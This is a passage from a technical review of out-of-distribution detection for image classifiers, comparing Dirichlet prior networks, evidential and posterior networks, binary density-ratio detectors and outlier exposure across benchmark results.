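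They first trained a classifier with the new loss, using 25,000 everyday photographs as outliers. The loss weights were λ_in = 0.1, λ_out = −1 and γ = 0.1. In the formula above, these values put the ideal switch between raising and lowering the logits where p_in(x) = p_out(x). The classifier rejected everyday photographs but couldn't recognize retina photographs from other sources as outliers. They therefore trained a second network as a detector and added 1,200 retina photographs from the Kaggle collection to its training outliers.

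They set the threshold so that 5% of the Singapore test photographs would be flagged by mistake, and compared the detector with the entropy of an ordinary network:

| Test images | Flagged by ordinary network | Flagged by new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (STL-10) | 0.3% | 100% |
| Textures | 1.7% | 97.7% |
| Retinas, Kaggle | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| Retinas, Messidor | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Retinas, Mayuri | 6.1% | 21.4% |

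The detector found nearly all the images that resembled its training outliers, but it missed about four in five retina photographs from Messidor and Mayuri, two collections absent from training. A hospital with a new camera therefore could not rely on it. The detector still did much better than the ordinary network, which flagged everyday photographs less often than the retinas it had trained on.

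Failing to flag the Messidor photographs as outliers may do little harm, because the classifier's predictions on them remained useful. Its AUROC for referral decisions was 91.0% on Messidor, compared with 92.9% on the Singapore photographs. It fell to 87.7% on Mayuri, where a warning would have been more valuable.

Nandy and colleagues combine the two networks into a rule for handling each image. If the classifier's mutual information is high, the system discards the image as something other than a retina. If only the detector's is high, a person examines the image. If both are low, the system accepts the classifier's prediction. The rule has no separate step for a photograph of a familiar kind that is on the borderline between referral and no referral. A network that behaved as intended would give such an image low mutual information, so the system would accept a prediction close to 50/50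 without review. Distinguishing ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones is useful only if the system also acts on the ambiguity, which here would require an additional threshold on maximum probability.

### Satellite images

Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution detection in satellite image classification*, applied the loss to about half a million small satellite images, which carry labels for 17 types of built-up and natural land. They trained five networks for each of three tests and measured the AUROC on images from regions absent from training:

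| In-domain | Training outliers | Test outliers | Maximum probability | Mutual information | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban land | non-urban land | water | 95.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Red channel of all images | green channel | blue channel | 74.0% | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| Urban land and vegetation | rock and pavement | water | 83.2% | 87.0% | 86.9% |

All three scores in a row come from the same networks, so the differences between them show how much the precision adds to the class probabilities. It adds less than a point in the first test and 11 points in the second. A single color channel probably makes many of the 17 types hard to tell apart, so the second test should contain the most ambiguous in-domain images. Class probabilities mislead a detector on such images, which may explain the larger gain. Gawlikowski and colleagues didn't measure ambiguity, so this explanation is only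 plausible. Still, comparing scores from the same networks gives better evidence for the separate precision signal than the CIFAR-100 comparison, where the loss and the score changed together.

Detection was harder in new regions. On images held back from the training regions, precision reached 99.2%, 95.0% and 95.5% in the three tests, 3 to 10 points higher than the table's figures for new regions. Precision apparently falls for a city on another continent because it looks unfamiliar, even though its label is in-domain. The study compared the method only with a binary in-or-out classifier, so it doesn't show whether reverse KL, outlier exposure or a positive λ_out would have done as well.

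### Work since 2021

Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues extended the satellite work to several datasets in *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (2022) and published their code. This is the closest to an outside replication, but the groups are not fully separate, since two of the satellite researchers, Sudipan Saha and Xiao Xiang Zhu, wrote a paper with Nandy, Hsu and Lee in 2021 on a different problem.

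As of 2026, no one seems to have repeated the CIFAR experiments independently, or tested the loss on images that people find ambiguous. Later papers that mention the method mostly just describe it. For example, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists the remote-sensing version among the few methods in a little-studied field.

A negative λ_out greatly lowers the differential entropy of the Dirichlet on outliers. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) nevertheless groups the method with prior networks that maximize this entropy, a description that is correct for the flat outputs of Malinin and Gales. Implementing the method from that description would train outliers towards the flat Dirichlet in the three-class table, which has a mutual information of 0.27 instead of 1.08.

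## Dirichlet models trained without outliers

The Dirichlet losses discussed so far all need example outliers. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a Dirichlet network that learns from labelled in-domain data alone. Many researchers now use "evidential deep learning" for the whole family of Dirichlet models, but here it means the 2018 method.

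### Evidence for each class

An evidential network replaces the softmax with an output layer that can't go below zero. Its output for class k is the evidence eₖ, and the concentration parameters are

αₖ = eₖ + 1

An input with no evidence for any class therefore gets the flat Dirichlet. The evidence also defines a belief bₖ for each class and a leftover mass u, usually called vacuity:

bₖ = eₖ / α₀, u = K / α₀

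The beliefs and the vacuity add up to one. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, 40 units of evidence for one class give a precision of 50, a belief of 0.8 and a vacuity of 0.2. Vacuity depends only on the precision, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the expected pairwise KL divergence.

These quantities come from subjective logic, which extends probability theory with an explicit way to express "I don't know". As with prior networks, the goal is to give ambiguous inputs what *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls a "balanced and certain" output, and outliers a "balanced and uncertain" one.

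*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) illustrates the difference with a classifier that decides whether a restaurant review is positive or negative. A lukewarm sentence about acceptable food at a low price gets the parameters (50, 50), which represent conflicting evidence. The sentence "Deep learning is data hungry" gets (1, 1), which represents missing evidence. Both sentences get class probabilities of 50/50, but the vacuity is 0.02 for the first and 1 for the second.

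### What the evidential loss rewards

Sensoy and colleagues train the network with the squared error between the label and a vector μ drawn from the Dirichlet. If yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the average over draws is

Σₖ (yₖ − Pₖ)² + Σₖ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) / (α₀ + 1)

The first sum is the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. By itself, this loss would reward unlimited evidence for every training input, including ambiguous ones.

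A regulariser counteracts this. It resets the output parameter of the labelled class to 1, then penalizes the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the flat Dirichlet. It therefore penalizes only evidence for incorrect labels. The penalty's weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

The trouble is that an ambiguous scrawl has no consistently correct label. If half of such scrawls have the label 4 and half the label 9, evidence for either digit is "misleading" half the time. With two classes and an output of (a, a), the average loss is

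1/2 + 1/[2(2a + 1)] + λ(ln a + 1/a − 1)

With λ = 1, this is smallest at a ≈ 1.12. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

| Input | Best output, λ = 1 | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | evidence for 4 grows without limit | approaches 0 |
| Scrawl, labels split 90/10 | (5.4, 1) | 0.31 |
| Scrawl, labels split 50/50 | (1.12, 1.12) | 0.89 |
| No evidence at all | (1, 1) | 1 |

The output for the evenly ambiguous scrawl should have resembled the output for the lukewarm review, but it is almost the same as the output for missing evidence. Sensoy and colleagues more or less intended this. They want the total evidence to shrink to zero for any sample that the network can't classify correctly, which includes a scrawl with conflicting labels.

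With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.01, the best output for the same scrawl is about (25, 25), with a vacuity of 0.04. Outliers can then have higher vacuity, but the loss still contains no outliers, so it doesn't constrain how much evidence the network assigns to them. Sensoy and colleagues describe evidence as coming from learned patterns, such as a large circle that suggests a zero. A shoe might contain few such patterns and so get little evidence, but this depends on how the network generalizes.

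Their experiments don't settle the matter. They trained one network on MNIST digits and tested it on letters, and trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. In both cases the evidential network's predictions on the unfamiliar images were closer to uniform than those of the other methods. But to compare the methods fairly, they scored each by the entropy of its class probabilities, which is the same for (50, 50) and (1, 1).

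In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), Davies, Cerutti and colleagues looked directly for the regulariser's side effect. They argued that the regulariser removes evidence wherever classes overlap, which ties the precision to data uncertainty. They trained 90 small networks on MNIST and compared the uncertainty for each digit with its recall, the share of its images that the network labels correctly. The correlation was −0.998 for evidential networks and −0.40 for prior networks, which train on outliers.

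They also trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the precision of each output alone. Precision is supposed to measure unfamiliarity, so it shouldn't reveal the label. For film reviews, the evidential network's precision predicted the sentiment with 94% accuracy, as good as the network's own predictions. With a prior network's precision, accuracy was 55%, barely above chance.

This evidence is indirect because recall describes a whole class rather than the ambiguity of one image. Davies and colleagues also mainly used a logarithmic version of the loss, though they report similar preliminary results with other versions. The two-class optimum suggests that the same mechanism applies to the squared error.

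### Posterior networks

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tried to build the missing constraint into the architecture. Their network first maps an input to a short vector of features z. For each class, a normalizing flow then estimates the density of z. A flow is an invertible transformation of a simple distribution, so its density can be calculated exactly. The concentration parameters are

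αₖ = 1 + Nₖ p(z | k)

where Nₖ is the number of training examples of class k. Suppose there are 6,000 examples each of the digits 4 and 9. A scrawl whose features have a density of 0.01 under both classes gets 60 units of evidence for each, and the output (61, 61). A shoe with a density of one in a million gets (1.006, 1.006), almost exactly the flat prior.

Each density must integrate to one, so evidence that is high in one region of feature space must be low elsewhere. An ordinary Dirichlet network has no such constraint and can assign any amount of evidence to an input unlike its training data.

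The loss combines the expected cross-entropy with a small reward, weighted at 10⁻⁵, for spreading the Dirichlet out, and it trains the features and the flows together. This may cause problems for ambiguous inputs, because training on labels tends to move the features of different classes apart. A scrawl gets plenty of evidence for both digits only if its features land where both densities are high. If they land in the gap between two tight clusters, the scrawl will look as unfamiliar as the shoe. An outlier can also look familiar if its features fall inside a cluster.

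Charpentier and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with a digit that could be a 0 or a 6, but they don't measure how well the network separates such digits from outliers. In their ordinary tests, with MNIST as the in-domain data, the precision α₀ achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 94.6% against Japanese characters and 97.2% against pictures of clothing. The same network's maximum class probability scored slightly higher, at 95.8% and 97.8%. When the network falls back to the flat prior on outliers, its class probabilities flatten too, so if the in-domain digits are clean, the precision detects outliers no better than the maximum probability does.

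Precision did detect outliers better than maximum probability on a set of sensor readings with two of its eleven classes held out, scoring 88.7% against 72.9%. Without the flows, precision's score fell to 31.2%, which Charpentier and colleagues take as evidence that density estimation is essential. But removing the flows also cut the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 55%, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect on outlier detection.

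The comparison with prior networks was also lopsided. Charpentier and colleagues trained the prior networks with random noise as outliers, reasoning that nobody knows the real outliers in advance. The reverse KL network trained this way classified only 65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas Malinin and Gales reported 92.5% with CIFAR-100 as the training outliers.

### KLoS and the two huskies

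Corbière, Lafon and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition*, kept the Dirichlet network but changed the score to KLoS, a single number meant to rise both when classes conflict and when evidence is missing. Their example compares a photograph of a husky, which a classifier might take for a wolf, with a drawing of a husky. The classifier gives both images a maximum probability of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.97, but KLoS is 97.85 for the photograph and 104.71 for the drawing, which should have less evidence behind it.

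KLoS, short for "KL on Simplex", measures how far the output is from a confident prediction of the same class:

KLoS(x) = KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(γ))

Here γ is 1 for every class except the predicted one, where it is 1 + 1/λ. With two classes and λ = 0.01, the reference is (101, 1). A clear digit with this output scores 0, an ambiguous digit with the ideal output of (51, 51) scores 66.8, and an outlier with (1, 1) scores 95.4.

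So KLoS separates the three ideal cases, but it adds two kinds of uncertainty together, and different combinations can give the same total. An output of (1.4, 1) has almost no evidence and a vacuity of 0.83, yet it scores 66.9, practically the same as the ambiguous scrawl, which has a vacuity of 0.02. KLoS is therefore useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction, but deciding whether to ask a person for a label or reject the input requires the two parts separately.

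Corbière and colleagues also measured mutual information in a network trained without outliers, using three overlapping clusters like those of Malinin and Gales. Mutual information fell as points moved away from the data. The network had learned nearly linear class scores, which keep growing with distance from the boundaries, so the most remote points got the most evidence. Entropy was also low at those points, while KLoS rose.

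KLoS can only use the predicted class, so for CIFAR-10 a second network, KLoSNet, was trained to predict the divergence from the reference for the true class. With TinyImageNet as the test outliers, KLoSNet reached an AUROC of 86.6%. Mutual information, which is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, reached 80.6%, less than the 82.3% for entropy, which mixes them with ambiguous inputs. Adding outliers to the training data helped only if they were well chosen. The AUROC of mutual information rose to 92.6% with CIFAR-100 but fell to 78.5% with images of house numbers.

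### Whether labels can teach second-order uncertainty

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines whether any of these losses rewards a truthful distribution over the class probabilities. An ordinary loss does reward truthful values for the probabilities themselves. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the average log loss is lowest for a forecast of 70%, so a model trained on many tosses will move toward that forecast.

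A distribution over the coin's possible biases has no matching target in the data. The coin has a single fixed bias, so no dataset contains draws from such a distribution. The distribution's width should describe what the model has learned so far, which depends on its prior and the number of tosses, and neither can be read from an individual label.

Bengs and colleagues therefore set two modest requirements. First, on average, uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probabilities.

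Consider a loss that averages an ordinary loss L over draws from the output distribution Q. If L is convex, as the log loss and the squared error are, Jensen's inequality gives

E_Q[L(μ, y)] ≥ L(E_Q[μ], y)

Replacing the distribution with its mean can only reduce the loss. The best output after ten tosses with seven heads is therefore a point mass at 70%, and it is still a point mass after ten thousand tosses. The output represents complete certainty about the probability of heads at every sample size, which violates the first requirement.

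Evidential losses avoid this by penalizing departures from the flat Dirichlet, but they apply the penalty to every training example. In proper Bayesian learning, the whole dataset shares one prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. Here each new example brings another copy of the prior, so its influence relative to the data stays the same. Bengs and colleagues argue that the output stays spread out forever if the penalty weight λ is large, and is certain from the start if λ is small.

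A fair coin is the simplest ambiguous input. A flat distribution over the probability of heads gives an average log loss of 1.00, and a point mass at 50% gives 0.69, so concentrating the distribution reduces the loss by only 0.31. For a coin that always lands heads, concentrating it reduces the loss by the full 1.00. A model that has learned that a coin is fair may therefore still output a fairly flat distribution.

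Their simulation of coin tosses is less convincing than their argument. Uncertainty falls as the sample grows, and its values depend almost entirely on λ divided by the sample size, as one would expect if the penalty entered once per dataset rather than once per example. The simulation therefore apparently tested a milder loss than the one they criticized. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, asks whether a proper scoring rule for such distributions could exist. Shen and colleagues summarize its result as an argument that one might not.

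### What the learned Dirichlet converges to

Shen and colleagues replaced these general arguments with a formula. They showed that the losses of posterior networks and of several related models are the reverse KL loss in another form, without its outlier term. For the losses based on cross-entropy, the best output is

αₖ = 1 + p(k | x) / λ

This is the optimum of a reverse KL prior network with β = 1/λ, so with λ = 0.01 an evenly ambiguous scrawl again gets the intended (51, 51). Without an outlier term, however, the model can flag a shoe as an outlier only because of its architecture or by chance.

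With λ = 1, the formula gives a fair coin the Dirichlet parameters (1.5, 1.5) and a coin that always lands heads the parameters (2, 1). The precision is 3 in both cases, so a score based on precision can't distinguish them. The differential entropy is −0.05 for the fair coin and −0.19 for the other. The fair coin is closer to the flat Dirichlet, which has an entropy of 0, so a score based on differential entropy would make known ambiguity look more like ignorance.

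Shen and colleagues had proved that the optimum does not depend on sample size, and trained networks behaved similarly. As the training set grew, accuracy rose but mutual information hardly changed. The estimate of data uncertainty also varied with λ, although data uncertainty is supposed to be a property of the task.

They also found an error in the earlier proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which took the differential entropy of a point mass to be zero, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, the penalty on a point mass is infinite, so a small λ produces a very narrow peak rather than a point mass. The criticism still holds because the width of that peak doesn't depend on the amount of data.

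The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the exact optimum, so a trained network may behave differently. It also doesn't quite cover the 2018 evidential loss. Shen and colleagues analyse a version that penalizes the whole output, whereas Sensoy and colleagues reset the parameter of the labelled class before applying the penalty. This reset lets evidence for clear inputs grow without limit and pushes ambiguous inputs towards the flat Dirichlet.

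One defence of these models is to reinterpret their uncertainty estimates. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes the network as an analyst within subjective logic. On that view, vacuity measures the support the network finds in a particular input, and it needn't shrink as the training set grows. This weakens the complaint about sample size, but it doesn't explain why an unfamiliar input should get little support, since the correspondence between opinions and Dirichlets only guarantees that each can be translated into the other. The models can also still detect outliers. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, detection generally improved at lower values of λ, which raise the precision of in-domain outputs.

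Their own repair brings back model uncertainty by training several classifiers on different random subsets of the training data, then fitting one Dirichlet network to their predictions. The classifiers provide a sample of plausible probability vectors for each input, which labels can't. If they all give a scrawl 50/50, the network learns a Dirichlet with a sharp central peak, and if they contradict each other, it learns a wide one. The final network still needs only one pass per input, but training it requires training all the classifiers first.

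This method, called Bootstrap Distillation, was among the best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for detecting outliers and for finding misclassified images. Its advantage was largest on CIFAR-100. Its uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. It relies on the classifiers disagreeing about outliers. The tests didn't separately examine images that people find ambiguous.

### The *probly* benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in November 2026 as part of *probly*, a software package and benchmark. They ran 23 uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and a similar set on CIFAR-10 with the smaller ResNet-18. Each method used its own measure of unfamiliarity, which was vacuity for evidential and posterior networks. They averaged AUROC over three training runs and reported it separately for "near" outliers, which resemble the in-domain classes, and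 "far" outliers, which are more distant. For ImageNet, the far outliers were textures and photographs of plants and animals.

| Model | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Evidential network | 86.1% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Posterior network | 83.7% | 88.7% | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Natural posterior network | 25.6% | 22.0% | – | – |

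Hofman and colleagues place evidential models among the worst performers on ImageNet. The posterior network came last there, not far above chance, and the evidential network ranked 19th of 24 entries (including the ordinary network) on far outliers. On CIFAR-10 the two ranked 16th and 17th of 27, and the evidential network's deficit of 2.2 points is no larger than the variation between its training runs. The natural posterior network, a later variant, ranked most in-domain images as stranger than the outliers.

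The ImageNet figures may partly reflect the difficulty of scaling these methods up. A posterior network has to estimate a separate density for each of 1,000 classes, here in a space of 16 features, and Charpentier and colleagues had already found that too many features reduce performance. The benchmark also fine-tuned networks already trained as ordinary classifiers, which may favour methods close to ordinary classification. Even so, adding either method to an existing ImageNet classifier in this way would have made outlier detection worse.

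Neither method was better than an ordinary network at identifying the model's own mistakes. Hofman and colleagues withheld each model's most uncertain predictions and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all fractions withheld. On ImageNet the average was 92.7% for the ordinary network, 90.7% for the evidential network and 87.9% for the posterior network.

The benchmark also includes CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human votes per image, and similar datasets. Hofman and colleagues used the votes to evaluate methods that output sets of probabilities or sets of labels. They didn't evaluate Dirichlet networks this way, so the results don't show whether vacuity separates disputed photographs from outliers.

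## Learning a separate decision on whether an input is in-domain

All the detectors so far belong to a network that must also choose a label. A more obvious solution is to train a second classifier that only decides whether an input is in-domain or an outlier. It needs example outliers, as outlier exposure does, but no class labels. A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 is a digit either way, so doubt about its label shouldn't affect this decision.

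### The density ratio

Let d(x) be the detector's probability that the input x is in-domain. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a weight λ on the outliers, x contributes

−p_in(x) ln d(x) − λ p_out(x) ln(1 − d(x))

to the loss, which is smallest when

d(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

This is r, which outlier exposure mixes with the label distribution. Here r appears without p(k | x). Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_out(x) shows that r depends on x only through the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), and increases with it. Changing λ changes the values of r but not how they rank inputs, so it doesn't affect the AUROC of an ideal detector, as Bitterwolf and colleagues prove.

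For any given rate of false alarms, a threshold on the density ratio catches the largest possible share of outliers drawn from p_out. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They also note that the ratio doesn't vanish as the training set grows, whereas model uncertainty does.

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an imaginary classifier that must name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same everywhere. Photographs of the common side are ambiguous in-domain inputs, for which the ideal classifier gives every country the same probability. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to give every country the same probability for them too, so its scores don't distinguish a chip from the common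 side of a coin. A binary detector can distinguish them because poker chips don't look like coins.

### How the training outliers determine the answer

The training data determine the numerator of the density ratio, but someone has to choose the outliers that determine the denominator. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, in-domain inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density ratio is then exp(2 − 2x). An input at x = −3 is very rare in the training data, yet with λ = 1 an ideal detector gives it a 99.97% probability of being in-domain. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the probability at x = −3 would be 2%.

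*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that when outliers are spread evenly over the input space, so that p_out is constant, flagging inputs with a low p_in(x) gives the best possible AUROC. But Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a perfect estimate of p_in(x) then ranks inputs exactly as a detector trained against uniform noise would, and learning to tell photographs from noise does little to help a detector recognize photographs of unfamiliar objects.

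Training on a large, varied set of outliers doesn't remove the problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate detector to distinguish CIFAR-10 from almost nine million OpenImages photographs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly accepted none of the OpenImages test photographs and 6% of the house-number images, but 84% of the CIFAR-100 images. Outlier exposure with the same training set wrongly accepted 54% of CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that both CIFAR datasets come from the same collection of tiny images, while the OpenImages photographs were shrunk from larger originals. The detector could then have separated its training sets partly by image quality, without learning much about the objects.

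*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) instead estimates the ratio directly, using an auxiliary reference dataset and a single pass through a network. With CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data, its AUROC was 86% for near outliers (CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and 92% for far ones (MNIST and house numbers). The ordinary network in the *probly* benchmark scored about the same, though it was tested on different far outliers.

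### A binary detector against a Dirichlet network

Nandy and colleagues anticipated the objection that a binary detector would make their Dirichlet loss unnecessary, and compared the two in an appendix. As in their main experiments, each CIFAR dataset supplied the training outliers for the other. The AUROCs, averaged over three runs, were:

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, binary | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet | CIFAR-100, binary | CIFAR-100, Dirichlet |
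|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.0% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 93.7% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 98.9% | 99.3% | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Textures | 99.7% | 99.7% | 65.4% | 85.2% |

The comparison slightly favours the Dirichlet network, because Nandy and colleagues reported whichever of its scores did best on each test set. The difference between the two tasks is still too large for that choice to explain.

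The binary detector clearly wins only on STL-10, and the value of that win is doubtful. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the detector has mostly learned to recognize the dataset. Many users might prefer the Dirichlet network's result of 85.3%.

The results for CIFAR-100 follow from the density ratio. The two binary detectors were trained on the same pair of datasets with the roles exchanged, so with equal weights the ideal output of one is one minus the ideal output of the other. If the first detector gives a photograph of tree bark a very low probability of being from CIFAR-10, the second should give it a very high probability of being from CIFAR-100. Nandy and colleagues make this argument themselves. The second detector's AUROC can still be well above 50%, because the bark only has to score lower than genuine CIFAR-100 photographs.

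The Dirichlet network had the same exchanged outliers, but its performance fell far less. Learning a hundred classes may force a network to represent what each class looks like, so a texture that fits none of them stands out. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide some support for this. Training a binary detector and a classifier as two outputs of one network reduced the detector's average miss rate from 23.5% to 19.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 32.5% to 31.9% on CIFAR-100.

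The binary detector lost on all five test sets, so coping with unfamiliar outliers apparently mattered more than ignoring label ambiguity. If ambiguous labels were the main obstacle in these tests, the detector should have had its greatest advantage on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary classifier gets 28% of images wrong. The comparison doesn't show how either method treats ambiguous images, because Nandy and colleagues didn't score them separately.

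### An extra class for "none of these"

A classifier can also decide whether an input is in-domain if it has an extra class for outliers. Its ideal output is r p(k | x) for each known class k and 1 − r for the extra class, where r is the probability that x is in-domain. A handwritten digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9 gets 0.5 for each and 0 for the extra class, while a shoe that resembles the training outliers gets almost all its probability in the extra class. Subtracting the extra class's probability from 1 gives r, so the ideal detector is the same as before.

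Another possible score is the largest probability among the known classes. It equals r × maxₖ p(k | x), so an outlier is missed only if it both looks in-domain and fits one class well. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this score missed 55% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 72% for the extra class alone. It missed more images of house numbers, which are easier to recognize as outliers (7.5% against 2.4%). The researchers recommend a combined score of this kind when the nature of the outliers is unknown.

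This protection brings back some of the original confusion. An in-domain image that could equally belong to any of ten classes scores 0.1, the same as a clear image with a 10% probability of being in-domain. The confusion is milder than under outlier exposure, because an image that is certain to be an outlier scores 0 rather than 0.1. The choice of method hardly matters on ordinary benchmarks, where outlier exposure, the extra class and the jointly trained detector each missed between 18% and 20% of outliers, averaged over five combinations of datasets.

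Li and colleagues tested the extra class with deliberately narrow training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". They then showed it images from the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. They measured closeness by comparing the class names using a language model, so the result for "mouse" may partly reflect the link between computer mice and keyboards, although the CIFAR-100 class contains the animal.

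The experiment exaggerates the difficulty because it uses only two classes of outliers, but the density ratio does predict this result. Training on millions of OpenImages photographs still left 72% of CIFAR-100 images undetected, which suggests that a larger collection of outliers only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works when its examples represent the outliers that will appear in use, a condition they consider unrealistic for tasks such as autonomous driving.

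### The cost of outlier exposure

Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, then tested them on images that looked different from the training images but still belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. These included STL-10 without its monkey class, CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and heavy compression. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%.

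The ideal output of outlier exposure mixes the label distribution, weighted by r, with a uniform one. This mixing doesn't explain the loss by itself, because the most probable label stays the same as long as r is above zero. But it multiplies the gap between the top two classes by r. If a blurred truck has an r of 0.1, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, and a small error in the network's output can then change the predicted label.

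Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but two other groups found almost no change. Nandy and colleagues measured 94.1% without outlier exposure and 94.2% with it, and Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.2% and 95.1%. On TinyImageNet, Nandy and colleagues did find a fall from 62.5% to 59.8%. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the training outliers. Neither Nandy's group nor Bitterwolf's measured accuracy on shifted images.

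A separate detector doesn't change the classifier's weights, so it avoids this damage, but it may still reject the same images. Li and colleagues want a network to classify the same STL-10 photographs, apart from the monkeys, that Nandy and colleagues want it to flag, so no threshold can satisfy both. A method's ability to flag a change in the data is also a poor guide to how well it identifies a model's unreliable predictions. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods by outlier detection and by how well they identified avoidable prediction errors on CIFAR-10H. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.18 for near outliers and 0.04 for far ones.

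### Ambiguous pixels in road scenes

Segmentation networks for autonomous driving assign a class such as "road", "car" or "person" to every pixel. An outlier is a group of pixels showing an unknown object, for example a deer or a fallen crate. The same image contains many ambiguous pixels that aren't part of unknown objects, such as those along the edge between a car and the road. Even a 1% false alarm rate would flag 20,000 pixels in an image of two million.

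*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) identifies false alarms, particularly around object boundaries, as one of the main problems in the field. Earlier methods suppressed or smoothed anomaly scores near boundaries, but engineers had to tune these corrections for each dataset. The paper's method instead uses the network's own segmentation to discard scores in regions such as sky or vegetation, keeping only those on the road and countable objects. This removes most false alarms, but it assumes that unknown objects look like countable things and often stand on the road. The method would miss a strange object that the network classifies as vegetation.

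Other methods look for whole objects. *OoDDINO* (2025) attributes many false alarms to background noise in per-pixel scores, so it finds candidate objects first, then selects pixels within them. Adding this method to an existing detector reduced the false positive rate from 11.7% to 7.8% on a benchmark of unusual objects, and from 0.6% to 0.06% on another of road obstacles. These rates are the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outlier pixels. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) outlines the road, treats gaps in it as candidates, and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to dismiss those that look like ordinary objects. It needs no retraining or example outliers.

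Both benchmark tracks come from *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021). The anomaly track defines outliers as objects outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, while the obstacle track includes anything in the driving area, whatever its class. Annotators marked ambiguous regions as "void", for instance where a scene differed greatly from Cityscapes. Excluding these regions makes the scores cleaner, but it also removes some of the pixels where ambiguity and unfamiliarity are hardest to tell apart.

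### Likelihood ratios with an evidential output

The usual way to train on outliers in this field is to paste unfamiliar objects into street scenes and teach the network to be uncertain about them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) point out that such networks often mistake rare known classes for unknown objects. They therefore trained a separate binary detector on features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network whose weights they left unchanged. They trained the detector on Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. If the detector gives a probability q that a pixel belongs to an outlier, q/(1 − q) estimates the likelihood ratio p_out/p_in.

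An output of q = 0.5 is ambiguous because the pixel's features may be common among both known and pasted objects, or the training data may contain hardly any similar features. A thousand examples of each kind of object give the same ratio as one of each. The detector therefore has a smaller version of the problem it was meant to solve, with "in-domain" and "outlier" as the two overlapping classes.

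Hölle and colleagues give the detector an evidential output to separate these cases. Evidence of 1,000 for each answer gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1001, 1001), and evidence of 0.01 for each gives (1.01, 1.01). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5 for each answer, but the vacuity is close to 0 for the first and close to 1 for the second.

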